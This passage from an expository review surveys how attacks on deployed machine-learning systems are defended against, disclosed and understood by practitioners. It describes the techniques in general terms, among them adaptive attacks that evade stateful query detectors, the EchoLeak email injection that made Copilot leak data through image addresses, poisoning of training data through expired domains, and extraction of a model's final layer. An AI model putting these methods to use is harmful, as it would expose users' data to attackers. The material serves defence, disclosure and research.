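Even when a company keeps its most valuable files away from the mail assistant, fraudsters keep trying new wordings and researchers keep finding new flaws. Security engineers expect this and keep defending the product for as long as anyone uses it. A typical robustness paper, by contrast, evaluates a fixed model once and reports a score. Of the 88 papers that Apruzzese and colleagues examined, only 20% included experiments on a real machine learning system, so most of the researchers had no working service in which to watch attackers respond.

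People who run large websites see those responses all the time. In *Facebook Immune System*, Stein, Chen and Mangla describe constant attacks by phishers, fraudsters and spammers who have skilled full-time staff, hijacked accounts and worldwide networks of infected computers. Facebook's defence, built over several years, checks activity in real time.

### Facebook's four layers

A spammer who wants to post a pornographic picture with a link on Facebook has to get past four layers. Apruzzese's team, which included a Meta employee, describe them in this order:

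| Layer | What it checks | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | Whether a program is acting instead of a person | Scripts, bots and rapid series of test queries |
| Access | Whether the account obtained its right to post legitimately | Fake or hijacked accounts, stolen access tokens |
| Activity | Whether the account behaves like a normal user | Unusual speed, contacts or mixture of actions |
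| Application | Whether the content breaks the rules | Nudity, hate speech, gun sales |

The first layers stop attacks at scale. Deep learning is most useful in the application layer, but few events get that far, and most of those are small violations by real people. A robustness researcher would probably test the application layer's classifier, which Facebook considers its last line of defence. An attack on it that needs thousands of automated queries would first have to get past the automation layer.

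The layers also share information. If an account looks suspicious but the evidence is too weak for the access layer to block it, the activity layer can allow it fewer actions per hour. A separate component then chooses the response, which may be to ban the user, remove the post, require proof that the user is human, or wait. Waiting denies the spammer the quick verdict that most black-box attacks rely on. Proofpoint's email filter, by contrast, gave attackers much more information by writing its scores into message headers.

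Apruzzese's team give no figures for how much each layer stops, so outsiders can't check how well the arrangement works. Other companies use similar designs. *Attacks against machine learning* describes Gmail's spam defence as a combination of a reputation system, a large linear classifier, a deep-learning classifier and some undisclosed techniques. An attacker has to write a message that gets past all of them.

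Several layers of defense help most when they fail on different inputs. Suppose two filters each miss 10% of spam. If their errors are independent, only 1% gets past both, but if they miss the same messages, 10% still does. An attack on one layer can also undermine the others. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* studies Gmail's malware detection, which relies on a learned model to identify each file's type, and finds that an attack on this model can weaken or bypass the whole system.

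### Noticing an attack in preparation

A black-box attacker usually submits many slightly different versions of one input. Each query may look harmless, but the series is suspicious. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) describes a detector that looks for such series. This is called a stateful defence because it keeps a record of earlier queries.

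The detector keeps a history for each account. A neural network $E$, which the provider keeps secret, turns every image into a short list of numbers, so that similar images get similar lists. For a new query $q$, the detector finds the $k$ most similar earlier queries, $N_k(q)$, and raises an alarm if their average distance from $q$ is below a threshold $\tau$:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{q' \in N_k(q)} \big\|E(q) - E(q')\big\|_2 < \tau$$

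Chen's team set $k$ to 50. The provider closes an account after each alarm, and the attacker has to open another, so the number of alarms is roughly the number of accounts an attack uses up. The table shows results on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Average alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient estimation, unmodified | 100% | 325,200 | 6,377 |
| Following the boundary between two labels, unmodified | 100% | 14,720 | 288 |
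| Gradient estimation with varied brightness | 55% | 13,500 | 264 |
| Gradient estimation with queries disguised by a neural network | 76% | 13,400 | 97 |
| Substitute model, counting only the next most likely label | 14% | 8,192 | 82 |

The unmodified attacks set off an alarm about every 51 queries, which is almost as early as possible because the detector needs 50 earlier queries for comparison. The last three attacks are adaptive. The most effective one used a neural network to alter each query so that the images looked different from one another but usually kept their label. This allowed about 138 queries per account.

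Chen and colleagues also estimated what the detector would cost attackers and the provider. Suppose the provider stores each user's last 10,000 queries, and the attacker knows when the next query would set off an alarm. The attacker can then send 10,000 unrelated images to clear the history. Avoiding 97 alarms this way takes about 970,000 queries, which would have cost roughly $1,500 at Google's prices at the time, compared with $20 without the detector. Storing the history would cost the provider less than a tenth of a cent per user per month.

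The detector can't catch an attack prepared entirely on a substitute model. It also does nothing against an attacker who would accept any misclassified image, because the classifier was wrong on 8% of ordinary images and about 13 random attempts would be enough to find one.

These detectors also raise false alarms. Chen's team set the threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary training images would trigger an alarm, and said a real service might need a lower rate. If that rate applied independently to each query, an honest user who submitted 1,000 images would have a 63% chance of losing their account. A lower threshold would spare more honest users but miss more attacks. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derived upper limits on the detection rate that a broad class of these detectors can reach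 at a given false-alarm rate.

### Better attacks on the detectors

Later detectors compared each query with those from all users, so opening more accounts no longer helped attackers. These detectors also rejected suspicious queries instead of closing accounts. One of them, Blacklight, stopped every unmodified attack tested in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023). But an attacker can learn something from each rejection about which queries the detector treats as too similar, and Feng's team designed attacks that do this. In their main comparison of three detectors on four datasets, for every combination they tested, at least one of the new attacks succeeded in 99% or more of cases. They estimate that the extra queries would cost an attacker only $1 to $18 on commercial services.

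The 2019 detector did worse than its designers' figures suggested. Feng and colleagues beat it by spreading ordinary attacks over 2 to 21 accounts. The detector still caught an account about every 50 queries, as intended, but its protection depended on how many queries the best available attack needed, and that number had fallen. The attacks in 2019 had needed many thousands of queries, while these needed at most about 1,100. Some of these also had an easier task, because they could see the model's confidence scores or aimed for any wrong label.

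*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) presents a newer detector and reports that the 2023 attack gets past it only by adding a lot of noise to the image. The paper argues that any other adaptive attack would need similar noise, but this is still a prediction, since nobody has yet reported an attack designed for this detector. Heavy noise also matters less than the paper assumes to some attackers, such as the boxing pirates, who would tolerate a grainy picture.

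### What a blocked query costs

Counting all queries equally can misjudge an attack on a spam or nudity filter. A platform lets people upload hundreds of holiday photos, but a few blocked pictures can cost a user the account. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, therefore give blocked queries a separate price:

$$\text{cost} = Q_{\text{total}}\, c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}}\, c_{\text{flagged}}$$

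$Q_{\text{total}}$ is the number of queries, each costing $c_0$, and $Q_{\text{flagged}}$ is the number that the filter blocks, each costing an additional $c_{\text{flagged}}$. An estimate based on the published rules of Facebook and Twitter puts the cost of a blocked query at 1,000 to 10,000 times that of an accepted one. In measurements of six existing attacks, the model gave between 50% and 84% of queries the label that the attacker wanted to avoid.

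An attacker can reduce the number of blocked queries by making more queries overall. Suppose a spammer wants to find the least blur that gets a banned picture past a filter, on a scale with 10,000 steps. Halving the range with each query takes about 14 queries, and the filter may block half of them. Starting with a heavy blur and reducing it one step at a time could take thousands of queries, but the filter blocks only the last one.

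Debenedetti's team modified several attacks in this way and tried one on a commercial nudity detector. The original attack needed 225 queries, of which 172 were blocked, and the modified version needed 311, of which 79 were blocked. The detector didn't penalise blocked queries, but Meta restricts an account for a day after seven violations. Under Meta's rule, an attacker who replaced each restricted account would need 25 accounts for the original attack and 12 for the modified one.

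The trade-off was much worse for attacks limited by the $L_2$ norm. The version with the fewest blocked queries cut their number by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 but made at least 350 times as many queries in total. A defender could exploit this by combining penalties for blocked content with a limit on uploads, since an attacker who reduces blocked queries has to make more queries in total, and vice versa.

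These methods only work if the defender sees the failed attempts. A fraudster who wants to attack the company's mail assistant can buy a subscription to the same product, practise on a private mailbox and send the company a single finished email. The company would see none of the failed attempts, but the provider might if it looks for them across all its customers.

### Why a model is hard to patch

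Engineers can often fix a flaw in ordinary software with a small change to the code, but a learned model has no faulty line to correct. If a phishing email gets past a learned filter, the error comes from many parameters that also determine how the filter classifies every other email. Retraining the filter on the missed email changes some of those other classifications too, and engineers have to test the new model to find out which.

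Other software may also depend on the distribution of the old model's scores. Suppose the mail server quarantines everything that scores above 0.8, and the retrained model is more accurate but gives lower scores overall. Phishing emails that used to score 0.85 might now score 0.75 and reach the inbox. Evtimov and colleagues found this kind of dependency in the product they examined, where later code relied on a model's outputs following a certain distribution. Systems that used stored outputs had to keep the old model running beside the new one until enough new data had accumulated. As a result, known flaws often remained unfixed for a long time.

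Some weaknesses have no known fix. Sinha and colleagues write that a decade of research on adversarial images has brought little progress. This understates the gains against attacks that make only small changes to an image, but it is fair for attacks without that limit. The researchers compare the problem to Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors, and to the Border Gateway Protocol, an insecure system for routing internet traffic that is too widely used to replace. Engineers deal with both by blocking known attacks where they can and making new ones harder.

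Evtimov's team found it faster to add separate defences around the main model than to change it. A new input check doesn't alter the main model's scores, so engineers can install it soon after a new attack and remove it if it causes trouble. For video, the team suggests watching for labels that keep changing, because physical objects designed to fool a model often work in some frames and fail in others.

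Input checks also have weaknesses. A web form can reject letters in a phone number field, but it is much harder to define an invalid photograph or email. A self-driving car should ignore a picture of a stop sign on a poster, yet the standard image collections don't label printed signs separately from real ones. Evtimov's team found that such checks were less robust and more improvised than the models they protected. If the check is a learned model, an attacker may be able to fool both the check and the model it protects.

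*Rapid Response* (2024) applies the same idea to jailbreaks. The provider watches for new jailbreaks, uses software to generate many variations of each one it finds, and trains a separate guard model to recognise them. In the paper's tests, training on a few examples greatly reduced the success rate of the known jailbreaks and of others unlike them, while refusals of harmless requests rose only modestly. The variations were important for catching unfamiliar jailbreaks. The method depends on the provider noticing new jailbreaks, but the paper leaves detecting them in real time to further research.

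The benefit of detection and repair depends on the total delay. Suppose people try a new jailbreak 200 times a day and 5% of attempts succeed. If the provider takes three days to notice and one to update the guard, 40 attempts succeed before the repair. Cutting the total delay to one day would reduce this to ten, as would cutting the success rate to 1.25% with the original delay. Like a lower success rate, a shorter delay helps most when each success does little damage.

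### Reporting a flaw: the example of EchoLeak

Outsiders find many flaws before the provider does. Suppose a researcher discovers that an email can make the mail assistant leak invoices through a calendar invitation. Publishing the discovery at once would help fraudsters, and keeping it secret would leave customers exposed. Coordinated disclosure is the usual compromise:

1. The researcher reports the flaw privately to the vendor, or to a coordinator if several vendors are involved.
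2. The vendor reproduces the problem and judges how serious it is.
3. The vendor prepares a repair while both sides keep the details secret.
4. They publish the flaw, ideally once the repair is available.

Researchers often set a deadline, commonly 45 or 90 days, after which they publish the flaw even if it hasn't been repaired. The published flaw usually gets a CVE identifier, a number in a public list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. Customers, vendors and security tools can use this number to refer to the flaw without confusing it with another.

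The EchoLeak vulnerability (CVE-2025-32711) fitted this process well. Researchers at Aim Security found that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's mail and files, leak internal data without the victim clicking on anything. When an employee later asked a related question, Copilot retrieved the email along with genuine documents and followed the email's hidden instructions. It then put confidential data in the address of an image, and the employee's software sent the data out by loading the image automatically.

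The attack had to get past a filter for prompt injections, a rule that removed outside links and a list of permitted web addresses. Aim reported the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and the details became public in June. Customers didn't have to install anything, and Microsoft said it knew of none who had been affected.

One company controlled the whole product, and the researchers could demonstrate a definite route from the email to the leak. Blocking that route at any point stops this attack, even if the next deceptive email would still fool the model. The attack on Proofpoint's filter also received an identifier, CVE-2019-20634, so the CVE system can cover a flaw in how a product uses a learned model.

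### Weaknesses shared by many models

The process is harder to apply when the weakness affects a whole technique. In 2020, Jonathan Spring and colleagues from CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates disclosures, considered what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE identifiers. They examined each stage of handling a flaw, from discovery to response, for both algorithms and individual trained models. They thought identifiers could help academic researchers communicate with the people who run deployed systems, since the two groups had no clear channel.

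That March, CERT/CC published a warning that an attacker who can influence the input can make classifiers trained by gradient descent give a wrong label. Nearly every modern neural network is trained this way. No single vendor could repair the flaw, and the warning offered only general precautions. A company reading it would learn that its phishing filter was probably vulnerable, but not which emails would get through or what to install to fix it.

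In 2024, Allen Householder and colleagues at CERT/CC drew lessons from AI cases the centre had handled. They treat AI systems as software that existing disclosure practice can cover with some adaptation. This view is most convincing for flaws like EchoLeak, where much of the problem is in ordinary software around the model.

Sinha's team propose separating the general weakness from each specific case. Security engineers already do this by listing types of flaw in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) and individual flaws in CVE. Prompt injection would be a type, and EchoLeak an instance. A vendor could then close the report on EchoLeak without claiming to have solved prompt injection. This works less well for a jailbreak that affects ten companies' models, because the companies may need different repairs and disagree about what counts as harmful.

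The usual deadline is also based on the assumption that a repair is possible. Sinha and colleagues suggest longer deadlines and coordination among more parties for flaws that take a long time to fix, especially in freely available models. A developer can publish a corrected version of such a model but can't recall copies already downloaded. However, a longer deadline leaves users uninformed for longer, and attackers may find the flaw themselves in the meantime.

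In 2025, Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued that developers of general-purpose AI need outside testers as well as their own. They proposed standard flaw reports with rules of conduct for testers, disclosure programmes that cover a broad range of flaws and protect testers legally, and better ways to share reports with every developer affected. A standard report could include the model's version and how often the attack works. The success rate matters because a provider that tries an injection ten times will probably see it fail every time if it works only 2% of the time.

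The dispute over red teaming described earlier includes whether AI flaws need their own disclosure centres. Handling a flaw like EchoLeak requires people who understand mail servers and web links, so the existing centres seem well placed to do it.

### Two research findings that changed products

Academic attacks on machine learning have sometimes led directly to repairs. In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed how an attacker could poison the very large image collections used to train many models. These collections are often lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Some of the addresses are on domains that have expired. An attacker can buy such a domain and replace the images, so that later users download something different from what the maintainers saw.

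Carlini's team calculated that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either of two large collections for $60. Earlier experiments suggested that this could be enough to plant a specific error in a model. The team told the maintainers about this before publishing and recommended adding a cryptographic hash for each image, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file does. Several maintainers then published hashes. Checking the hashes also rejects images that a website has merely resized, so users lose some harmless data.

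In 2024, Carlini and another group extracted part of several commercial language models through their public interfaces. For each possible next token, a language model computes a score. The last step multiplies an internal list of $d$ numbers, $h(x)$, by a matrix $W$ with one row for each of the $v$ tokens in the vocabulary:

$$z(x) = W\,h(x), \qquad W \in \mathbb{R}^{v \times d}$$

The vocabulary is much larger than $d$, so the scores $z(x)$ can't vary freely. If $d$ is 2,000 and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, every list of 100,000 scores is a combination of the same 2,000 columns of $W$. An attacker who collects somewhat more than 2,000 such lists can therefore calculate $d$, and can recover $W$ except for an unknown change of coordinates. The interfaces showed only a few of the highest scores, but they also let users raise the scores of chosen tokens, which was enough to reconstruct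 the rest.

Recovering this final layer cost less than $20 for two of OpenAI's smaller models. The attack did not reveal the rest of either model. Before the paper appeared, the researchers informed the affected companies, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to prevent or hinder the attack.

The repairs in both cases left the models unchanged. Maintainers added a check to the download, and the companies restricted what users could request. That made the findings much easier to act on than a new adversarial example, which would have required a company to retrain a model and hope nothing else got worse.

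### Bounties and legal protection in 2026

Many companies pay outsiders who report flaws, but they differ on which AI flaws qualify. Google opened a separate bounty programme for AI products in October 2025, with standard rewards of up to $20,000. It pays for attacks that make a product take a harmful action or leak private data, and excludes jailbreaks that only make a model produce forbidden text. OpenAI's bounty for safety problems, started in March 2026, covers prompt injections against its agents but also excludes general jailbreaks. The Anthropic programme described earlier paid specifically for jailbreaks.

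Google's distinction is practical because an engineer can verify that an invoice reached a stranger and then block the route it took. But a researcher who finds a new jailbreak may only be able to submit a feedback form, with no reward, even if the jailbreak works on several companies' models. The researcher could be tempted to publish it immediately, and every provider would then have to respond at once.

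Legal risk can also discourage reports. Testing a jailbreak usually means asking for content that the provider's terms forbid, so an honest tester may lose their account or face a lawsuit. In 2022, the US Department of Justice told its prosecutors not to use the main federal anti-hacking law to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't prevent private lawsuits, and it's unclear whether it covers tests for bias or harmful text, which may not count as security research.

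American copyright law also restricts getting around technical protections. It has an exception for security research, but in 2024 the government declined to add one for research on the trustworthiness of AI. The next regular review is due in 2027.

Companies can voluntarily offer researchers legal protection. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other companies, published a standard promise for AI research. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith testing as authorised and not to take legal action over it. The promise binds only the companies that adopt it, so a researcher whose jailbreak works on several models may have protection for only some of them.

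Companies also face more reporting duties. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, requires manufacturers to report actively exploited flaws in their digital products from September 11, 2026, with a first warning within 24 hours. A flaw that only a friendly researcher has found doesn't trigger this duty. Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, but the law focuses on catastrophic risks. If an injected email made the mail assistant send one company's invoices to a fraudster, the California law would almost certainly not apply. The EU duty would apply only if the assistant counted as a covered product and its manufacturer found out about the attack.

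## What researchers and practitioners learn from each other

Bug bounties alert individual companies to specific flaws. General findings, such as how to test a defence or which attacks are common, have to spread through papers, courses, software libraries and conversations between colleagues. Since 2020, several teams have asked people who build machine learning systems how much of the research has reached them.

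### What practitioners had heard of

Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020). The interviewers, all from Microsoft, wanted to speak to a developer and a person responsible for security at each one, though in small organisations one person sometimes did both jobs. All 28 organisations said the security of their AI systems mattered to their business. But only five had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, six were ready to assign staff to it, and three said they secured their machine learning systems.

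Each organisation also chose the attack that would harm it most. Ten chose poisoning, six chose theft of the model, and only two chose adversarial examples, the subject of most academic work. News coverage may have influenced these choices more than research papers did. One financial company said it was worried by a 2016 incident in which Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post abuse. Each organisation could choose only one attack, but the reported choices add up to 29, which doesn't match the number of organisations, so at least one figure is wrong.

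A machine learning library can be free of ordinary bugs and still produce a model that an attacker can fool. If a company trains its phishing filter on unsuitable examples, for instance, a flawless library won't correct what the filter learns. Many security analysts assumed instead that popular libraries were already safe from attacks that fool models, because large companies publish them.

Boenisch, Battis and colleagues (2021), in *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems*, surveyed individuals instead of organisations. Their online questionnaire ran from July to October 2020 and had 83 respondents, all practitioners, after the team removed 11 students. Of these respondents, 24% had heard of none of the four attacks it described, which included evasion and poisoning. About 65% considered the security of their models important or very important, but they were no better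 informed than the others. Awareness increased with years of experience in machine learning but not with academic degrees, and only 30% had learned anything about the subject at university.

Up to half of the respondents had used general measures such as access control. Few had used adversarial training, although more had heard of it.

Boenisch's team also scored each person's awareness on a scale from 0 to 1, and the median was 0.39. The scale runs from the least aware respondent to the most aware, so the median can't show whether awareness was low in absolute terms. The 24% figure is better evidence of absolute awareness.

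### Whole workflows and vague threats

For *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (2022), Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues interviewed 15 people at European start-ups and asked them to draw their systems and mark possible attacks. Eleven presented their project as a sequence of steps, six mentioned several uses of machine learning or several such sequences, and five described the model as part of a larger product. Most researchers study one model in isolation. Robust accuracy measures only the model, but a similar drawing of the phishing filter would also include the software that extracts features from each email, the mail server, and perhaps an analyst who checks uncertain cases.

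Security testing partly supports the practitioners' wider view. When Evtimov and colleagues attacked a deployed product, they often found the vulnerabilities in the code that connected its models. After a red-team exercise on Microsoft systems that rely on machine learning, Anderson similarly concluded in *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* (2021) that access control and permissions were still the most important protection. The summary of his talk gives no counts, so we can't tell from it how much more these controls mattered than a robust model.

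However, the people Bieringer's team interviewed were often vague about the attacks. One started discussing evasion but ended up talking about access keys. Another thought of malicious Python libraries when asked about backdoors, which in machine learning are hidden triggers planted in a model during training. A third placed threats "everywhere", which is not specific enough for an engineer to test.

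It is sensible to think about keys and models together, because an attacker who wants a company's invoices will use whichever route works, but people go wrong when they assume that protecting one also protects the other. In *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) interviewed someone whose company let customers query its models over the internet. The interviewee believed that an attacker would need access to the company's internal systems to create adversarial examples, but an attacker could search for them through the interface that customers used.

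Some companies had useful defences without realising it. Eight of the 15 people in Bieringer's study mentioned measures that make attacks on a model harder, but several had introduced them for other reasons. For example, people reviewed uncertain outputs to improve quality, which also gave them a chance to notice an attack. A company that doesn't know the review helps with security might remove it to save money.

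### Few confirmed attacks

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems. Twenty-four (17.3%) said yes, and the researchers asked them to describe what had happened. This survey is separate from the later one of 271 people about attackers' access.

| What the description showed | Replies |
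|---|---|
| Evasion of a model | 3 |
| Poisoning of training data | 2 |
| A data breach, probably unrelated to machine learning | 6 |
| Another conventional attack, such as stealing computing power | 4 |
| Too little detail to tell | 9 |

Even the five replies about machine learning are uncertain evidence of attacks. Two of the evasion cases were image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the people who reported them doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. One of the poisoning reports was vague.

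In the other poisoning case, workers who labelled training data felt threatened by automation, so they delayed or sabotaged the labelling, without using an attack algorithm. A robustness researcher might measure how many wrong labels the model could tolerate. A security engineer would treat the workers as insiders with a motive and might have two people label each item independently, but neither approach would remove the workers' reason for sabotage.

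Respondents who considered an attack irrelevant often had a plausible reason. For poisoning, the most common reason (given 14 times) was that outsiders couldn't reach the training data. One organisation, for example, collected all its data in its own clinical studies. For evasion, respondents said in 11 replies that an attacker couldn't reach the inputs, and in seven they doubted that anyone would want to attack. But in five replies about evasion, respondents discussed the training data, which an evasion attack doesn't change, so some had dismissed a threat they misunderstood.

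Grosse's team also asked about a made-up attack, in which a pattern in the training data deletes the model. Some respondents rated it highly relevant, but its average rating was well below those of the real attacks. This suggests that most respondents weren't calling every threat serious.

People who knew more about attacks on machine learning were more worried about them. Learning about the attacks may have worried them, or worried people may have been more likely to study the attacks. Organisations tended to have more protective measures if they had experienced a circumvention, expected one, or had used machine learning in production for longer.

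### Why published defences go unused

Mink's team interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers to find out what keeps companies from using defences. Nearly half had never heard of adversarial machine learning, and only one had implemented any defence against it.

The subject was rarely part of the courses, certificates or company training that participants had taken. Some had come across it by chance in a podcast or blog, but these covered attacks more than defences. Research papers contained the details but were hard to use. A participant who worked for a defence contractor guessed that one practitioner in ten could read them. Others said that papers seldom explain how to apply a method to a real product and published results are hard to reproduce.

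Participants usually tested their models for accuracy. One promised colleagues a treat if they could break the model, which comes close to red teaming, but the colleagues had no attack tools and were mostly looking for ordinary errors. None monitored their models for attacks, so an absence of known incidents at their companies is weak evidence that nobody had attacked them.

Even participants who wanted a defence faced practical obstacles. In many companies nobody was responsible for the model's security, and the machine learning and security teams hardly spoke to each other. Some of the people who prepared data didn't know which models would be trained on it. The participant from the defence contractor estimated that the necessary specialists could cost millions of dollars a year. Another said that a bank wouldn't accept a less accurate model, because errors cost the bank money.

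Several participants said they would first look for a defence in the software or cloud service they already used, but none knew of one. In 2020, Siva Kumar and colleagues listed CleverHans, SecML and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which are free tools for testing models against attacks. Very few of the people Boenisch and colleagues surveyed had used CleverHans or the Toolbox, so publishing a tool evidently wasn't enough to get people to use it. A test that ran by default in a popular library would probably reach far more people.

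Ignoring the published defences may have harmed companies less than these findings suggest. Many of the defences for image classifiers failed once researchers designed attacks specifically for them. A company that adopted one in 2018 could have made its model slower or less accurate and gained little protection from a determined attacker. Mink and colleagues don't recommend particular defences, partly because attackers may soon defeat them. They advise companies to prepare for attacks by monitoring their models and deciding who is responsible for them.

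The lesson that defences need testing against adaptive attacks has outlasted most of the defences themselves. Buyers could have avoided many bad purchases just by asking whether a defence had been tested this way.

### What small samples can show

Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed only 12 professionals for *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*. In the academic half, they tested security exercises on university students, so the study doesn't compare practitioners with researchers.

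They report that professionals with a background in security were more concerned about attacks on machine learning, whereas a background in machine learning made no clear difference. The two tests for security gave p-values of 0.017 and 0.035, and the two for machine learning gave 0.101 and 0.056. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no connection, and researchers usually require it to be below a threshold of 0.05. With only 12 people, one different answer could move a result across that threshold. The team also ran six such tests, and a common correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. That lowers it to about 0.008, which neither security result meets.

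The other studies were larger, but each one recruited people in a way that could affect its results.

| Study | Respondents | Recruitment | Likely effect on the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siva Kumar and colleagues | 28 organisations | Mostly security-sensitive fields, no start-ups | More security expertise than average |
| Boenisch and colleagues | 83 people | Unpaid, mainly through social media | More people already interested in security |
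| Bieringer and colleagues | 15 people | Personal contacts and start-up databases | Small companies, many staff with doctorates |
| Grosse and colleagues | 139 people | Personal contacts and online communities | Fewer people who felt they knew too little |
| Mink and colleagues | 21 people | Paid, through the freelancing site Upwork | Younger people and more freelancers |
| Kakkad and colleagues | 12 people | A conference for women in cybersecurity and a university's alumni | More people who work in security |

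Selection can matter more than sample size. Of the 1,471 people who opened the questionnaire by Boenisch's team, only 94 finished it. Let $u$ be the true share of practitioners who had heard of none of the four attacks, and suppose they were $r$ times as likely to finish as everyone else. Their expected share of the sample is then

$$\frac{r\,u}{r\,u + (1-u)}$$

If uninformed people were half as likely to finish, $r$ would be 0.5, and the 24% in the sample would correspond to a true share of about 39%. Nobody knows the real value of $r$, so the exact percentage is unreliable.

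The studies' agreement is more convincing than any single figure. Several of these samples probably overrepresented people interested in security, yet the researchers still found little knowledge of attacks on models. Mink's team avoided this bias by not mentioning security when they recruited, and found the same. Interviews are useful even when they can't measure how common something is, because a single one can establish that a real company confused a model backdoor with a malicious library.

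These studies provide little evidence about teams that build language-model agents, because most of the data were collected before such agents were widespread. Even the 2026 paper uses data from professionals recruited at a conference in 2023. Developers of a mail assistant may well know more about prompt injection than earlier developers knew about adversarial examples, since ordinary security news now covers prompt injection.

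Researchers have also distorted some of these findings when citing them. According to the summary of the Microsoft study, 25 of 28 organisations lacked the right tools. The detailed results give 22 of 25, because three government bodies didn't answer satisfactorily. In his 2021 talk, Anderson cited a recent survey, apparently this one, as showing that almost 90% of corporations and government bodies weren't equipped to protect their models. Even if the 28 organisations had been a random sample, the true share could have been from about 72% to 98%.

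The title of the paper by Boenisch's team quotes one respondent, who explained that the systems in question were for research and not in production. Apruzzese and colleagues attribute the quotation to "many" developers and describe the survey of 139 people as interviews with hundreds. Kakkad's team understates Boenisch's sample as 72 people.

### What practitioners can teach researchers

Researchers tested only neural networks in 78 (89%) of the 88 conference papers that Apruzzese's team reviewed. They worked on computer vision in 63% of the papers and used standard benchmark data in 80%. Companies rely on a wider range of methods. Of the 12 professionals in Kakkad's small sample, ten had worked with decision trees and nine with neural networks.

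Standard datasets make results easy to compare, but if nearly all researchers use the same kinds of model and data, a weakness in a fraud detector built from decision trees may get little attention. Apruzzese's team also saw an encouraging trend toward more papers about attackers who ignore the model and attack another part of the system.

The proposed term "invisible" describes systems whose workings most users never see. For instance, an employee whose connection fails can't tell whether a network intrusion detector, an administrator or a faulty cable caused the failure.

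The team want researchers and companies to work together more often. Their own paper describes Facebook's defences in detail that outsiders could hardly have provided, because its authors include employees of Meta and the security company Norton as well as university researchers. However, a company that opens its systems to researchers also decides what they may publish.

They also call for a "just culture" around source code. The term comes from safety management in fields such as aviation, where staff can report honest mistakes without fear of punishment. A researcher who expects ridicule over a programming error may keep the code private, so nobody else can find the error. The re-tests of image defences show the value of openness, because the defences' designers could check the attacks for themselves. Companies have more to lose by admitting mistakes, because the details could help attackers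 or lead to a lawsuit.

Security teams also need products that few researchers build. Siva Kumar's group asked for model logs that existing monitoring software can read, detection rules that analysts can share, attack tests that run automatically whenever developers change the code, and instructions for responding to an attack. An investigator could use such logs to trace a stolen invoice to the email used to manipulate the mail assistant.

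Some security methods also need further research before they work with learned models. Static analysis, for example, searches source code for known kinds of mistake without running it, but it can't find a model's mistakes because they are in the model's parameters. Siva Kumar's team reported that researchers had hardly explored an equivalent for attacks on machine learning.

### Shared lists and a shared conference

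One of the Microsoft team's requests was for researchers to register new attacks in a public collection modelled on ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. Later in 2020, MITRE, Microsoft and several partners published a first such catalogue for machine learning, which became MITRE ATLAS in 2021.

ATLAS borrows its structure from security engineering. It arranges techniques by what the attacker is trying to do at each stage, such as gathering information, gaining access or stealing data. Many of the techniques, including adversarial examples and poisoning, come from robustness research. Its case studies include the bypasses of Cylance's antivirus product and Proofpoint's email filter, so an analyst can see how researchers combined several steps to defeat each product.

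The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of attacks and defences called AI 100-2. The 2025 edition covers models that classify or predict and models that generate text or images. It draws its types of attack largely from academic work and sorts them by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities and by the stage of learning at which they occur. The goals include damaging a system's availability or integrity, which security engineers have long tried to protect. If developers read the taxonomy, a shared definition of "backdoor" could prevent misunderstandings like the one in Bieringer's interview.

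OWASP's list of the ten main risks for language-model applications, first published in 2023, is shorter and easier for developers to use. Prompt injection comes from recent work on language models, but other entries apply long-standing security principles. "Excessive agency", for instance, means giving a model more permissions or independence than its task needs, which violates least privilege. A company can't use the ranking to determine which risk matters most in its own product, because the answer is different for an assistant that never sends anything than for one that can make payments.

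Researchers from both fields also meet at SaTML, an academic conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, first held in 2023. Apruzzese's team published their paper there. Researchers can use the conference to publish work that combines model testing with security engineering, but practitioners may still find a conference paper as hard to use as the ones Mink's participants complained about.

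The surveys offer little evidence that developers use these resources. Most of the data predate OWASP's list and the 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy. ATLAS had existed for about two years when Mink's paper appeared, but the study's participants had mainly learned about attacks from research papers, blogs and podcasts. Press coverage of a list, or a mention of it in a company's policy, doesn't show that anyone changed a product because of the list.

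Microsoft has published stronger evidence for an older set of practices, the Security Development Lifecycle, which it developed after a worm spread through its server software in 2001. Siva Kumar's team cites a 45% fall in reported vulnerabilities between Windows XP and Windows Vista, and a 91% fall between two versions of a database product. Other changes to the software may have contributed, and the figures are for Microsoft's own products. Researchers could make a similar comparison for ATLAS or OWASP's list by counting successful attacks on products before and after their developers adopted it.

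### Explanations for the gap

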